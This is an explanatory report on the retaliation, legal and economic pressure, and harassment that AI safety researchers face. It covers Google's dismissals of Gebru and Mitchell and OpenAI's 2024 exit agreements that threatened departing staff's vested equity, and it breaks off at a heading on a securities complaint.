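# Threats to AI safety researchers: retaliation, legal and economic pressure, physical danger, and the protections available

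## Who comes under pressure, from whom, and how the evidence is graded

AI safety researchers study the risks of artificial intelligence. Some work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models. Others work for outside organizations that test those models, or in universities, government agencies and nonprofits. Since 2020, companies have dismissed some of these researchers, threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares, and served critics with legal demands for documents. Politicians have attacked parts of the field, and some people have faced threats of violence. In several of these cases, the two sides still disagree about what happened or why.

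The kind of pressure a researcher faces depends on who applies it. Employers have the most direct tools, since they can dismiss a researcher, hold back shares or invoke a signed contract. A company can't dismiss an outside critic, but it can close the critic's account, refuse access to its models, sue, or demand the critic's emails as part of an existing lawsuit. Governments can cut a researcher's grant, shut the government office where they work or refuse them a visa. Strangers can harass researchers or turn up at their homes without needing any legal power.

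The remedies also differ. A law against retaliation (harm that an employer or other powerful party does to someone for raising a concern) may help an engineer whose manager fires her over a safety report. It usually doesn't help a nonprofit director who never worked for the company he criticizes. If he faces a broad demand for documents, he needs a lawyer he can afford and a judge to narrow the demand. Both the engineer and the director need the police if someone stalks them.

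### What each group stands to lose

Company staff risk their jobs and, because frontier companies pay researchers partly in shares, sometimes a large part of their wealth. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the job may also lose the right to stay in the country. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, counts a threat to report workers' immigration status as retaliation because it is likely to deter them from complaining. Its example concerns undocumented farm workers who complain of sexual harassment. An AI researcher on a work visa faces similar pressure, but the EEOC's rule would not cover her if her complaint were about a dangerous model rather than discrimination.

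Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are organizations independent of the developer that test models or investigate incidents. They depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that evaluators need permission as well as access. Many models are open to any paying customer, but the terms of service often prohibit the probing that safety research requires. A tester who finds a flaw therefore risks a ban, or even legal action, for doing the test.

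Academics use the same models under the same terms. They also depend on research grants, many from governments, and on visas for foreign students and staff. Tenure makes a professor hard to dismiss, but it does not protect the professor's doctoral students. Government scientists are in some ways better protected. Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the models. But those protections do not stop an administration from ending a research program or closing the office that ran it.

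Nonprofit critics have no job at the company to lose, but they are vulnerable over money and confidentiality. A small organization may have no lawyer on staff and may have promised its donors or sources discretion. Anyone publicly known in the AI debate can attract physical threats, including people who work for the companies.

### At-will employment and the contracts around it

Most US employment is at will, which the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) defines as an arrangement that the employer can end at any time, for any reason except an illegal one, or for no reason. The employee can leave just as freely. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) counts 49 states that follow this doctrine, with Montana the exception. A contract can override the default, but according to the NCSL, companies typically negotiate individual agreements only with high-level employees. Most other countries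 let employers dismiss only for cause, so a researcher in London may be harder to dismiss than one doing the same work in San Francisco.

An American researcher who thinks her dismissal was unfair has no legal claim unless she can show that it was for a reason the law forbids. Statutes forbid some reasons, such as race or sex. Courts in many states have added an exception for dismissals that offend "public policy", such as firing someone who refuses to lie under oath, but they often read it narrowly. Ali gives the case of Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia who reported that co-workers were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime on the repairs. The sabotage was a crime, and Jarrell alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down. His employer fired him within a year of his report. In 2023 the court ruled for the employer, reasoning that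 the criminal statute protected property and did not set out a substantial public policy.

Contracts can restrict a researcher further. Two kinds matter here, and people often confuse them:

- A nondisclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information. Every frontier company has secrets with a fair claim to protection, such as the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained system) and the details of security flaws.
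- A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticize the company, even with facts that are already public.

A former employee bound only by a nondisclosure agreement can still publicly call the company reckless, as long as she reveals no secrets. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits such criticism, and the ban is permanent if the agreement has no end date.

Such a contract gets its force from the employee's equity. Employees usually earn their shares, or share-like units, in installments. If a company grants 400 units over four years and an employee leaves after two, she has earned 200 units, which are vested, and loses the other 200, which are unvested. Losing unvested equity on departure is ordinary, but a threat to vested equity is a threat to take back pay for work already done. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked his vested equity at OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign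 a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of that equity at nearly $2 million.

### Subpoenas to people outside the lawsuit

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. In American federal courts, a party to a lawsuit can send one to someone outside the case. The law firm Troutman Pepper, in *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?*, explains that the demand can cover documents, electronic records and physical objects. The requested material must be relevant, but the test for relevance is loose. In a 2015 case, the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio said that courts read the rules for obtaining evidence before trial, known as discovery rules, liberally to permit broad requests.

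The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* require a court to cancel or modify a subpoena that leaves too little time to comply, demands privileged material when no exception applies, or imposes an undue burden. But the court acts "on timely motion", so someone has to object, which generally means paying a lawyer. The New York Law Journal (2020) warned that people with no stake in a case can face significant burden and expense, especially when the subpoena covers electronic records.

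A subpoena's purpose is hard to judge from outside, because a company that needs evidence and one that wants to frighten and exhaust a critic could send the same document. The scope of the request is the best clue. A company can easily defend a request for messages about the events in the lawsuit, but it has more to explain if it asks about a critic's dealings with donors or legislators.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

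An employee who claims retaliation has to connect her complaint to the harm that followed, which can be hard. Under the EEOC's guidance, which covers only claims under the discrimination laws, the employer must have known about the complaint, and the evidence must make it more likely than not that the employer retaliated. The employer does not have to disprove the claim. Against a private employer, the employee must show "but-for" causation, meaning that the employer would not have acted without the retaliatory motive, though that motive need not be the only cause.

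In one of the agency's examples, managers admit to being "mad" at an employee for filing a discrimination charge, and later fire her. Her retaliation claim still fails, because she had repeatedly broken safety rules and defied her supervisor, and the company had warned her before she filed the charge that further violations could get her fired.

Employers rarely admit even that much, so most claims rest on indirect evidence. The employee can point to suspicious timing, an explanation that changed between the dismissal meeting and the later written defense, or proof that colleagues did the same thing without punishment. If the employer's stated reason turns out to be false, a court may infer retaliation, but it doesn't have to, because the employer may have been hiding some other embarrassment. Under some whistleblower statutes, the employee has to prove less than the but-for test requires,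 but she still has to respond to the employer's version of events.

Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger law, describe such a conflict at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The EEOC lists such timing as evidence in an employee's favor, but misconduct of the kind alleged can defeat a retaliation claim. Outsiders can't determine why she was dismissed from the two sides' public statements alone.

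AI companies can also explain a dismissal by saying that the employee mishandled confidential information, which can be very close to the act of raising a concern. Safety researchers work with secrets, and some of them talk to outside evaluators as part of the job. In 2024, two members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, reportedly lost their jobs for alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Such an accusation may be entirely true. The employer may also be calling a conversation a leak when the employee would call it a warning, and the dispute is then about what she was authorized to say and to whom.

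Official figures give a rough idea of how often retaliation complaints succeed across American industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that receives such complaints under some 25 federal statutes, none specific to AI, recorded 3,649 outcomes in fiscal year 2023. It found merit in 23 complaints, fewer than one in a hundred. Another 868, about 24%, ended in settlements, which OSHA counts as positive for the employee. It dismissed 2,154, or 59%. These figures do not show how many employers retaliated, because complaints also fail when they are weak or fall outside the statutes.

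### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower law developed in response to wrongdoing such as fraud, pollution and unsafe workplaces. An employee who reports falsified accounts can point to the rule that the company broke. Ali writes that in most states the law protects private employees only if they report illegal conduct or conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal, and California's general statute follows this pattern.

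Two of his cases show how much can fall outside it. Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia, told her managers that a patient's suicide attempt was possible only because of severe understaffing, and they fired her. Her claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime; the court treated staffing as a matter of "internal policy". In Ohio, a dental assistant and a hygienist warned their employer about a dentist who came to work hungover and had injured a patient. The employer fired the hygienist and, by the assistant's account, fired her too. Their claim under Ohio's whistleblower statute failed because the court saw nothing criminal in what they had reported, but a separate claim based on public policy went forward.

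Frontier AI companies have many such internal policies, including rules about which tests a model must pass before release. Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025 that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. An employee who reported the breach would then have been in roughly the same position as Coward. Many of the harms that worry safety researchers also have not happened yet, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control, and there may be no offense to report until it is too late to prevent the harm. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Some newer statutes, including California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protect certain reports of danger.

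Protecting only reports of lawbreaking has some merit, because a judge can check whether a rule exists and an employer can know in advance what it must not punish. Ali acknowledges that courts have worried about holding employers liable under standards too vague to guide them. The difficulty is greater in AI, where a court might have to decide whether a fear was reasonable while experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. A disclosure can also reveal trade secrets or show an attacker where a system is weak. These are reasons to take care over who receives a warning and what counts as a reasonable belief, but they are much weaker reasons to leave an employee unprotected when she confidentially reports a specific danger to a regulator.

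### Documented, disputed and self-reported claims

Accounts of these cases often mix solid facts and guesses in one sentence, so it helps to grade each claim separately. A documented claim is supported by a document or official finding, such as a contract, a court ruling or a company's written statement. A claim is disputed if named parties contradict each other about it, and self-reported if it rests on one person's word.

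A single event can involve documented, disputed and self-reported claims. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The firings are documented, since both sides agree that they took place and CBS News quotes the company's statement and the researchers' letter in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The reason is disputed. OpenAI says the three violated its policies on handling sensitive information, while Balesni says the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak's account of how he was told the reason is self-reported. In a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, gave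 no details and put nothing in writing.

The grades describe how well a claim is supported, not whether it is true. A dismissal letter documents the employer's stated reason, but the real reason may still be in dispute. A self-reported claim may be entirely accurate, since private conversations often leave no other evidence, and an email or sworn testimony could later confirm it. An employer's failure to deny such a claim is weak confirmation at best. In its statement on the three researchers, which the Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A company with that policy may leave false accusations unanswered along with true ones.

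## Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, 2020–2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harms of AI. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google fired Mitchell the following February, accusing her of taking confidential files. Both women worked on harms that AI already causes, such as face analysis software that performs badly on Black women, rather than on the danger of losing control of future systems. But their case was an early and public example of a company falling out with the people it had hired to study the risks of its technology.

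### The paper and its review

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the Google team. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because they saw such a model as a statistical mimic that repeats language without knowing what it implies.

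"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" collected earlier findings on the energy that training consumes and on the biases hidden in collections of text too large for anyone to check. It reported no new experiments. Simonite (2021) writes in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that one academic who read the submitted draft called it "middle of the road". But the subject was commercially sensitive because Google's search engine already used the company's language model BERT, which the paper mentioned more than a dozen times.

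Google and its critics agree on the timetable of the internal review but not on whether it was unusual. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that Gebru's team had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for their comments. Platformer published his email in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Vice reports that the paper went in for review on October 7 and that Google approved it the next day. A group of Google employees responded to Dean with internal data showing that most reviews took place just before the deadline and 41% after it. If those figures are right, Gebru's team failed to meet a two-week requirement that Google seldom enforced.

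### The order to withdraw it

In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru in a video meeting to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed faults, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not give it to her.

According to Gebru's recollection and notes from the time, the document criticized the paper as too bleak and said it treated some topics "casually", but proposed no specific edits. She wrote a six-page reply asking how to revise it. Google later told Simonite that managers had been guarded partly because they feared she would spread their comments around the company. That explanation also supports her complaint that she could not answer her reviewers properly.

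In his email, Dean objected on scientific grounds that the paper ignored research showing that newer models used energy more efficiently and overlooked recent work on reducing bias. In February 2021 he told staff that citing environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" was a problem, according to a recording reported by Dastin and Dave (2021) in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Gebru defended the citation.

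Dean's objections don't explain the order very well. Authors usually respond to complaints about missing citations by revising, and Gebru had asked for guidance on how to do that. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, though that doesn't prove Dean was wrong about the energy figures.

### Resignation or dismissal

On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. The second went to an internal mailing list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the company's AI lab. In it she accused Google of silencing marginalized people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference".

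Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes her reply that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". Kacholia said the speed was necessary because parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Dean told staff that Google accepted Gebru's "decision to resign". According to Information Age, Gebru wrote on Twitter that she "hadn't resigned" and had planned to respond after her vacation.

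Platformer printed the message to the mailing list but not the one to Kacholia. The exact wording of the second message matters most here, but the two sides largely agree on its contents. According to The Next Web, Gebru acknowledged setting conditions and saying that she would otherwise "work on a last date". She had therefore raised the possibility of leaving, but only at a later date and only if Google refused her terms. Google ended her job at once and cited her conduct. "Dismissal" is therefore the better word, although the company was still calling it a resignation in June 2021.

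Google's motive is much harder to establish. Simonite could not determine who decided to block the paper, or why managers removed Gebru so abruptly. Some colleagues believed Google was protecting a profitable technology. Others suspected a turf war with internal teams that worked more closely with product groups.

Gebru had also been in conflict with management for two years over its treatment of women and Black employees. After she and a colleague warned Dean that a male researcher had faced an earlier accusation of sexual harassment, the man's lawyers accused them of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised the two women to hire their own. An anonymous Google researcher described Gebru's behavior as "very far outside the norm". Any of these conflicts could have contributed to the decision, so the timing alone can't show that Gebru lost her job because of the paper.

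### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru and began gathering evidence about it. Sources inside the company told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her own corporate email account, where she had recorded incidents she considered discriminatory. Google began investigating her on January 19, 2021, and locked her out of its systems. It fired her on February 19.

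Google told Axios that it had found "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, and accused Mitchell of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Google also said that investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline (Reuters, *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*). Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Her lawyers also linked her dismissal to those concerns.

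Mitchell's firing and Google's stated reason for it are documented, but Google's statement did not identify the files, so outsiders can't tell whether she took business secrets and colleagues' data or mostly her own notes. It also remains disputed whether Google would have fired another employee for the same conduct.

Employees who expect to challenge their employer have good reason to keep evidence. But copying it from company systems can give the employer a separate and possibly legitimate reason to fire them, similar to the one OpenAI gave for its October 2026 dismissals.

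### Online harassment

After Gebru's exit, she and her defenders also became targets of online abuse. Two early accounts, *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist* (Goforth, 2021) and The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (2021), focus on Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, and Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower who had once pleaded guilty to harassing executives at his old firm.

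Domingos called Gebru's defenders "deranged activists" and shared anonymous attacks on her character. Lissack tweeted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the dispute. He reported Bender to her university for "research misconduct", and told a member of Gebru's former team that she was "next". When a woman collected screenshots of his posts, he wrote to her, "You have been warned", and emailed her husband. Anonymous accounts sent Gebru racist abuse, including messages telling her to "go back to Africa".

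Tweets and emails document much of this, and the two men disputed what it meant more than whether it happened. Lissack told Goforth that he only wanted to show that the paper was unsound. He admitted to The Verge that Twitter had drawn him in too far, but defended his warning to the woman, saying she had organized a campaign to get him banned. Domingos denied creating a fake account and said that Gebru and her allies had attacked and defamed him. Warning a critic and then contacting her husband is intimidation, unlike harsh criticism of a published argument, which is part of academic life even when it is unfair.

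Nobody has publicly established who ran the anonymous accounts. Google told The Verge that two supposed employees who had attacked Gebru on Twitter did not work there. Neither account offers evidence that Google organized the abuse, although Gebru said that Dean had enabled it by staying silent for months. On March 1 Dean wrote that neither he nor Google had any connection to Lissack, and that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who didn't want to hear from him.

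### Protest and departures

By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition condemning Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Her team demanded an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command. Google did not reinstate her. David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, resigned in protest, and Bengio left for Apple after 14 years. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A leading AI fairness conference, which had accepted the paper, dropped Google as a sponsor.

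Google announced on the day it fired Mitchell that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not publish the findings. Dean apologized for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity". The company put Marian Croak, a senior Black executive, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI and related subjects, and said it would take diversity into account when evaluating senior executives.

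Google had faced claims of retaliation before. In November 2018, thousands of employees walked out over its treatment of women, after a report that it had paid $90 million to an executive accused of sexual harassment. Meredith Whittaker, one of the organizers, said in April 2019 that Google had told her she could stay only if she gave up her AI ethics work, including her role at New York University's AI Now Institute. Google denied retaliating and said it routinely reassigned staff as its needs changed. Whittaker left that year.

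Most of the main figures rebuilt their careers elsewhere. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 to study AI without depending on a technology company. *Timnit Gebru*, an undated online profile, describes her as still running an independent institute. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, in 2021. Whittaker became president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app, in 2022.

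### How Google controlled what its researchers published

Employers have ordinary reasons to review research before publication, since a paper can reveal trade secrets, expose private data or contain embarrassing mistakes. In 2020 Google added a further check for "sensitive topics", which included China, the oil industry and bias in its own services. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing some of these topics. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

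One case involved a study of content recommendation systems, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation and unfair results. The published paper instead said that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the same review.

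Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, described similar changes to a paper showing that language models can reproduce private data from their training text. In an internal email that Dastin and Dave saw, he wrote that company lawyers had replaced "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". They had also removed references to Google's technology and a finding about leaked copyrighted text. Google denied trying to control the tone and said its lawyers were correcting legal terms. That could explain removing a word such as "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it explains the change from "dangers" to "risks" less well.

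In February 2021 Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive-topics process "is and was confusing". Google promised clearer rules by the middle of the year, with a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. A Google source later told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would require more input from lawyers and product teams. Google kept control of the process, though the reforms may have made it more predictable.

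Google could not stop the publication of "Stochastic Parrots" because two of its authors worked at the University of Washington. The paper appeared in March 2021 with four listed authors instead of the original seven, and Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". She said through a lawyer that Google had ordered her real name removed. If all seven authors had worked at Google, they would have had to choose between publishing the paper and keeping their jobs.

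That spring, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. This would help readers judge the papers that companies approve, but it would not address papers that managers block before submission. Gebru's case is not enough to establish how common such blocking is. Dean said that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, but he did not say how many the company had blocked.

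## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to employees' shares, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a contract never to criticize the company.

The news site Vox revealed the practice on May 17, 2024, and published some of the paperwork the following week. Two documents show most of how it worked. One is the separation letter and "General Release" that OpenAI (2024) prepared for people who resigned. The other, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), sets the rules for a holding company through which employees owned their equity.

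### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI employees received "units", which worked much like shares. Under the Aestas agreement, a quarter of the units vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly installments over the next three years. Anyone who left before then lost their unvested units, as is normal.

Unusually, the former employee also had to give the company a "general release of claims" within 60 days of leaving, promising not to sue over anything that had happened up to then. If she didn't, the company would cancel her vested units too, and she would have to pay back any distributions she was therefore not entitled to. The release had to be in a form "acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI add other terms later. A new recruit reading that phrase would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.

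OpenAI's letter to a resigning employee repeated the 60-day condition. However, the release itself became void if she did not sign it within seven days. Missing that deadline did not immediately cancel her units, but she then needed OpenAI to send her another acceptable form before the 60 days ran out.

In a follow-up report, Vox found two cases in which the exit documents expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and the representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

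Companies often pay departing staff extra money in return for a release. OpenAI's release offered only the units that the employee had already earned. In exchange she gave up her existing legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed. She also accepted three terms that affected what she could say afterwards:

- **Non-disparagement.** She could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone outside the company in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements or safety warnings. It also protected OpenAI's officers, employees and investors.
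- **Secrecy.** She had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell only her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- **Recovery of equity.** If OpenAI established that she had broken these promises, it could take back the units and charge her its legal fees. She therefore remained at risk after signing.

The release made exceptions for giving information to a state or federal agency, obeying a court order, and using labor law rights to act together with co-workers. It had no clear exception for talking to a journalist, a member of Congress or another safety researcher.

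It is unclear whether people who signed the agreement could acknowledge that it existed. According to Vox's first report, in a passage that Willison quotes, even acknowledging the agreement violated it. The published release expressly makes only its terms confidential. However, it also permits disclosure of "this Agreement or its terms" when the law requires it, an exception that would be unnecessary if signers could mention the agreement freely. Vox may also have seen a different version. The secrecy mattered because the public could not tell whether a former employee who never criticized OpenAI had nothing bad to report or had promised to keep quiet.

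### OpenAI's control over share sales

OpenAI was a private company, so nobody could sell its units on a stock exchange. The Aestas agreement also barred holders from transferring units without the company's consent. In practice, employees sold their units through "tender offers", occasional sales that the company organized or approved. The holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity, decided who could take part, how many units they could sell and at what price.

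This gave OpenAI a second way to press people who would not sign. One former employee rejected the first release and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. Instead, it told him in new documents that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed.

The agreement gave the company two more powers over former employees. It could buy out their units at any time for "fair market value", whether or not they wanted to sell. It could also remove a member and cancel the person's units if it had cause, or if it decided in good faith that continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Losing the job was not by itself a ground for cancellation, so the power was somewhat narrower than Vox's description of it as a way to wipe out the equity of anyone OpenAI dismissed. But "materially adverse" is a vague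 standard, and a company could plausibly apply it to a prominent critic.

A California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". One could reasonably argue that a court would not have enforced the release, because the employee received nothing new for signing it. OpenAI could have replied that the employee never owned the units outright, having accepted the 60-day condition when receiving them. Few people would want to risk most of their savings to test the question in court, and OpenAI withdrew the threat before any court ruled on it.

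### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, Fortune (2024) reports. He left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

Kokotajlo wrote in a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this total included the equity. If the units were worth $2 million, slightly more than the reported figure, the family would have had about $350,000 without them. This calculation is rough because the 85% is self-reported and the dollar value is an estimate.

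Using those figures, his options looked like this:

| Choice | What happens to the $2 million | What he can say about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | He keeps the units and can sell them in tender offers that OpenAI lets him join | No disparagement for life; a breach could cost him the units and OpenAI's legal fees |
| Refuse, and OpenAI cancels the units | He loses all of it, and the family has about $350,000 | He can criticize the company but not reveal its confidential information |
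| Refuse, and OpenAI bars him from share sales | He keeps $2 million on paper but has no practical way to sell | The same as if OpenAI had canceled the units |

Being barred from selling equity would have been much better than having it cancelled, but still costly. OpenAI's valuation was over $80 billion in the spring of 2024. It reached $157 billion in October, and a tender offer at the end of the year used a matching price of $210 a share, according to Fortune (2024). If Kokotajlo's units had risen in line with the valuation, they would have been worth nearly $4 million. While barred from selling, he could not have used any of that to buy a house or pay a lawyer, and he could have lost all of it if the company had later failed. OpenAI could also have said truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

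Kokotajlo refused to sign in April 2024, when OpenAI was telling departing staff in its paperwork that they would lose their units if they did not sign. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He took on no new obligations when he left, but remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. OpenAI did not cancel his units, worth nearly $2 million, and he confirmed in May that he still had them.

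### Altman's apology

OpenAI first told Vox, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it had never canceled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated this on May 18. He apologized for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The documents make part of that statement hard to assess. Altman signed the Aestas agreement on April 10, 2023, and Vox counted three signatures on its last page, all his. He therefore formally approved the arrangement he said he knew nothing about, though signing a long legal document does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause on releases. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge.

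Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. He took responsibility for the delay. His position is more awkward than Altman's because, as general counsel, he had signed a separation letter that states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence.

No public evidence contradicts the claim that OpenAI never canceled anyone's vested units. But the threat could work even if the company never carried it out, and Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed.

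On May 23, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms and said it would remove such clauses from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI did not say how many of these existed. It might have negotiated them with people who left on bad terms, who could have had the most to criticize.

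### What the first promises left open

Former employees noticed that OpenAI's promise not to cancel their units did not guarantee they could sell them. One emailed the company in late May to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He wrote that he and others needed answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation". He shared the correspondence with CNBC, and Newsio (2024) republished it.

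OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". Even if the price was the same, former employees could not always sell as much. CNBC's reporting, republished as Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), found that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Someone who had left with $6 million would have needed three such sales to cash out. Former employees who had joined competitors had faced exclusion altogether, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Vox.

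In June 2024 the company changed these rules. It gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who worked for competitors take part, and promised not to enforce the clause on forced buyouts. It kept one preference for current staff, who would sell first if a tender offer attracted more sellers than the buyers had agreed to take. CNBC also noted that the new document did not address "donation rounds", in which employees could give vested equity to charity for a tax benefit. Former employees had reason to fear being excluded from these rounds.

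The June announcement dealt with forced buyouts and share sales. CNBC's account of it does not mention the separate power to cancel the units of a member whose presence was "materially adverse" to the company. OpenAI's general promise never to take away vested equity should rule out using that power, but a former employee would be safer if the company had deleted the clause.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

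Kokotajlo was one of the 13 current and former AI company employees who published the "Right to Warn" letter on June 4, 2024. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company had disbanded its Superalignment team weeks earlier. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Newsio, 2024).

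The signatories asked frontier AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It should give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It should support open criticism and let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
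4. It should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle responded directly to OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company had conceded much of it by the end of June. The fourth asks for considerably more, because it would protect an employee who revealed confidential information after deciding for herself that the internal process had failed. She might be wrong about the danger or might expose a security weakness. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. They argued that without the fourth principle, a company could ignore every internal warning and still punish anyone who went public.

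OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but it did not commit to the four principles. Some outsiders wanted more evidence from the signatories. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied the allegation.

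Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why they offered so little detail. That is plausible, since OpenAI had lifted most of the non-disparagement terms but not the duty to protect confidential information. But outsiders can't check this explanation, because people withholding serious evidence for legal reasons look the same as people who have none.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

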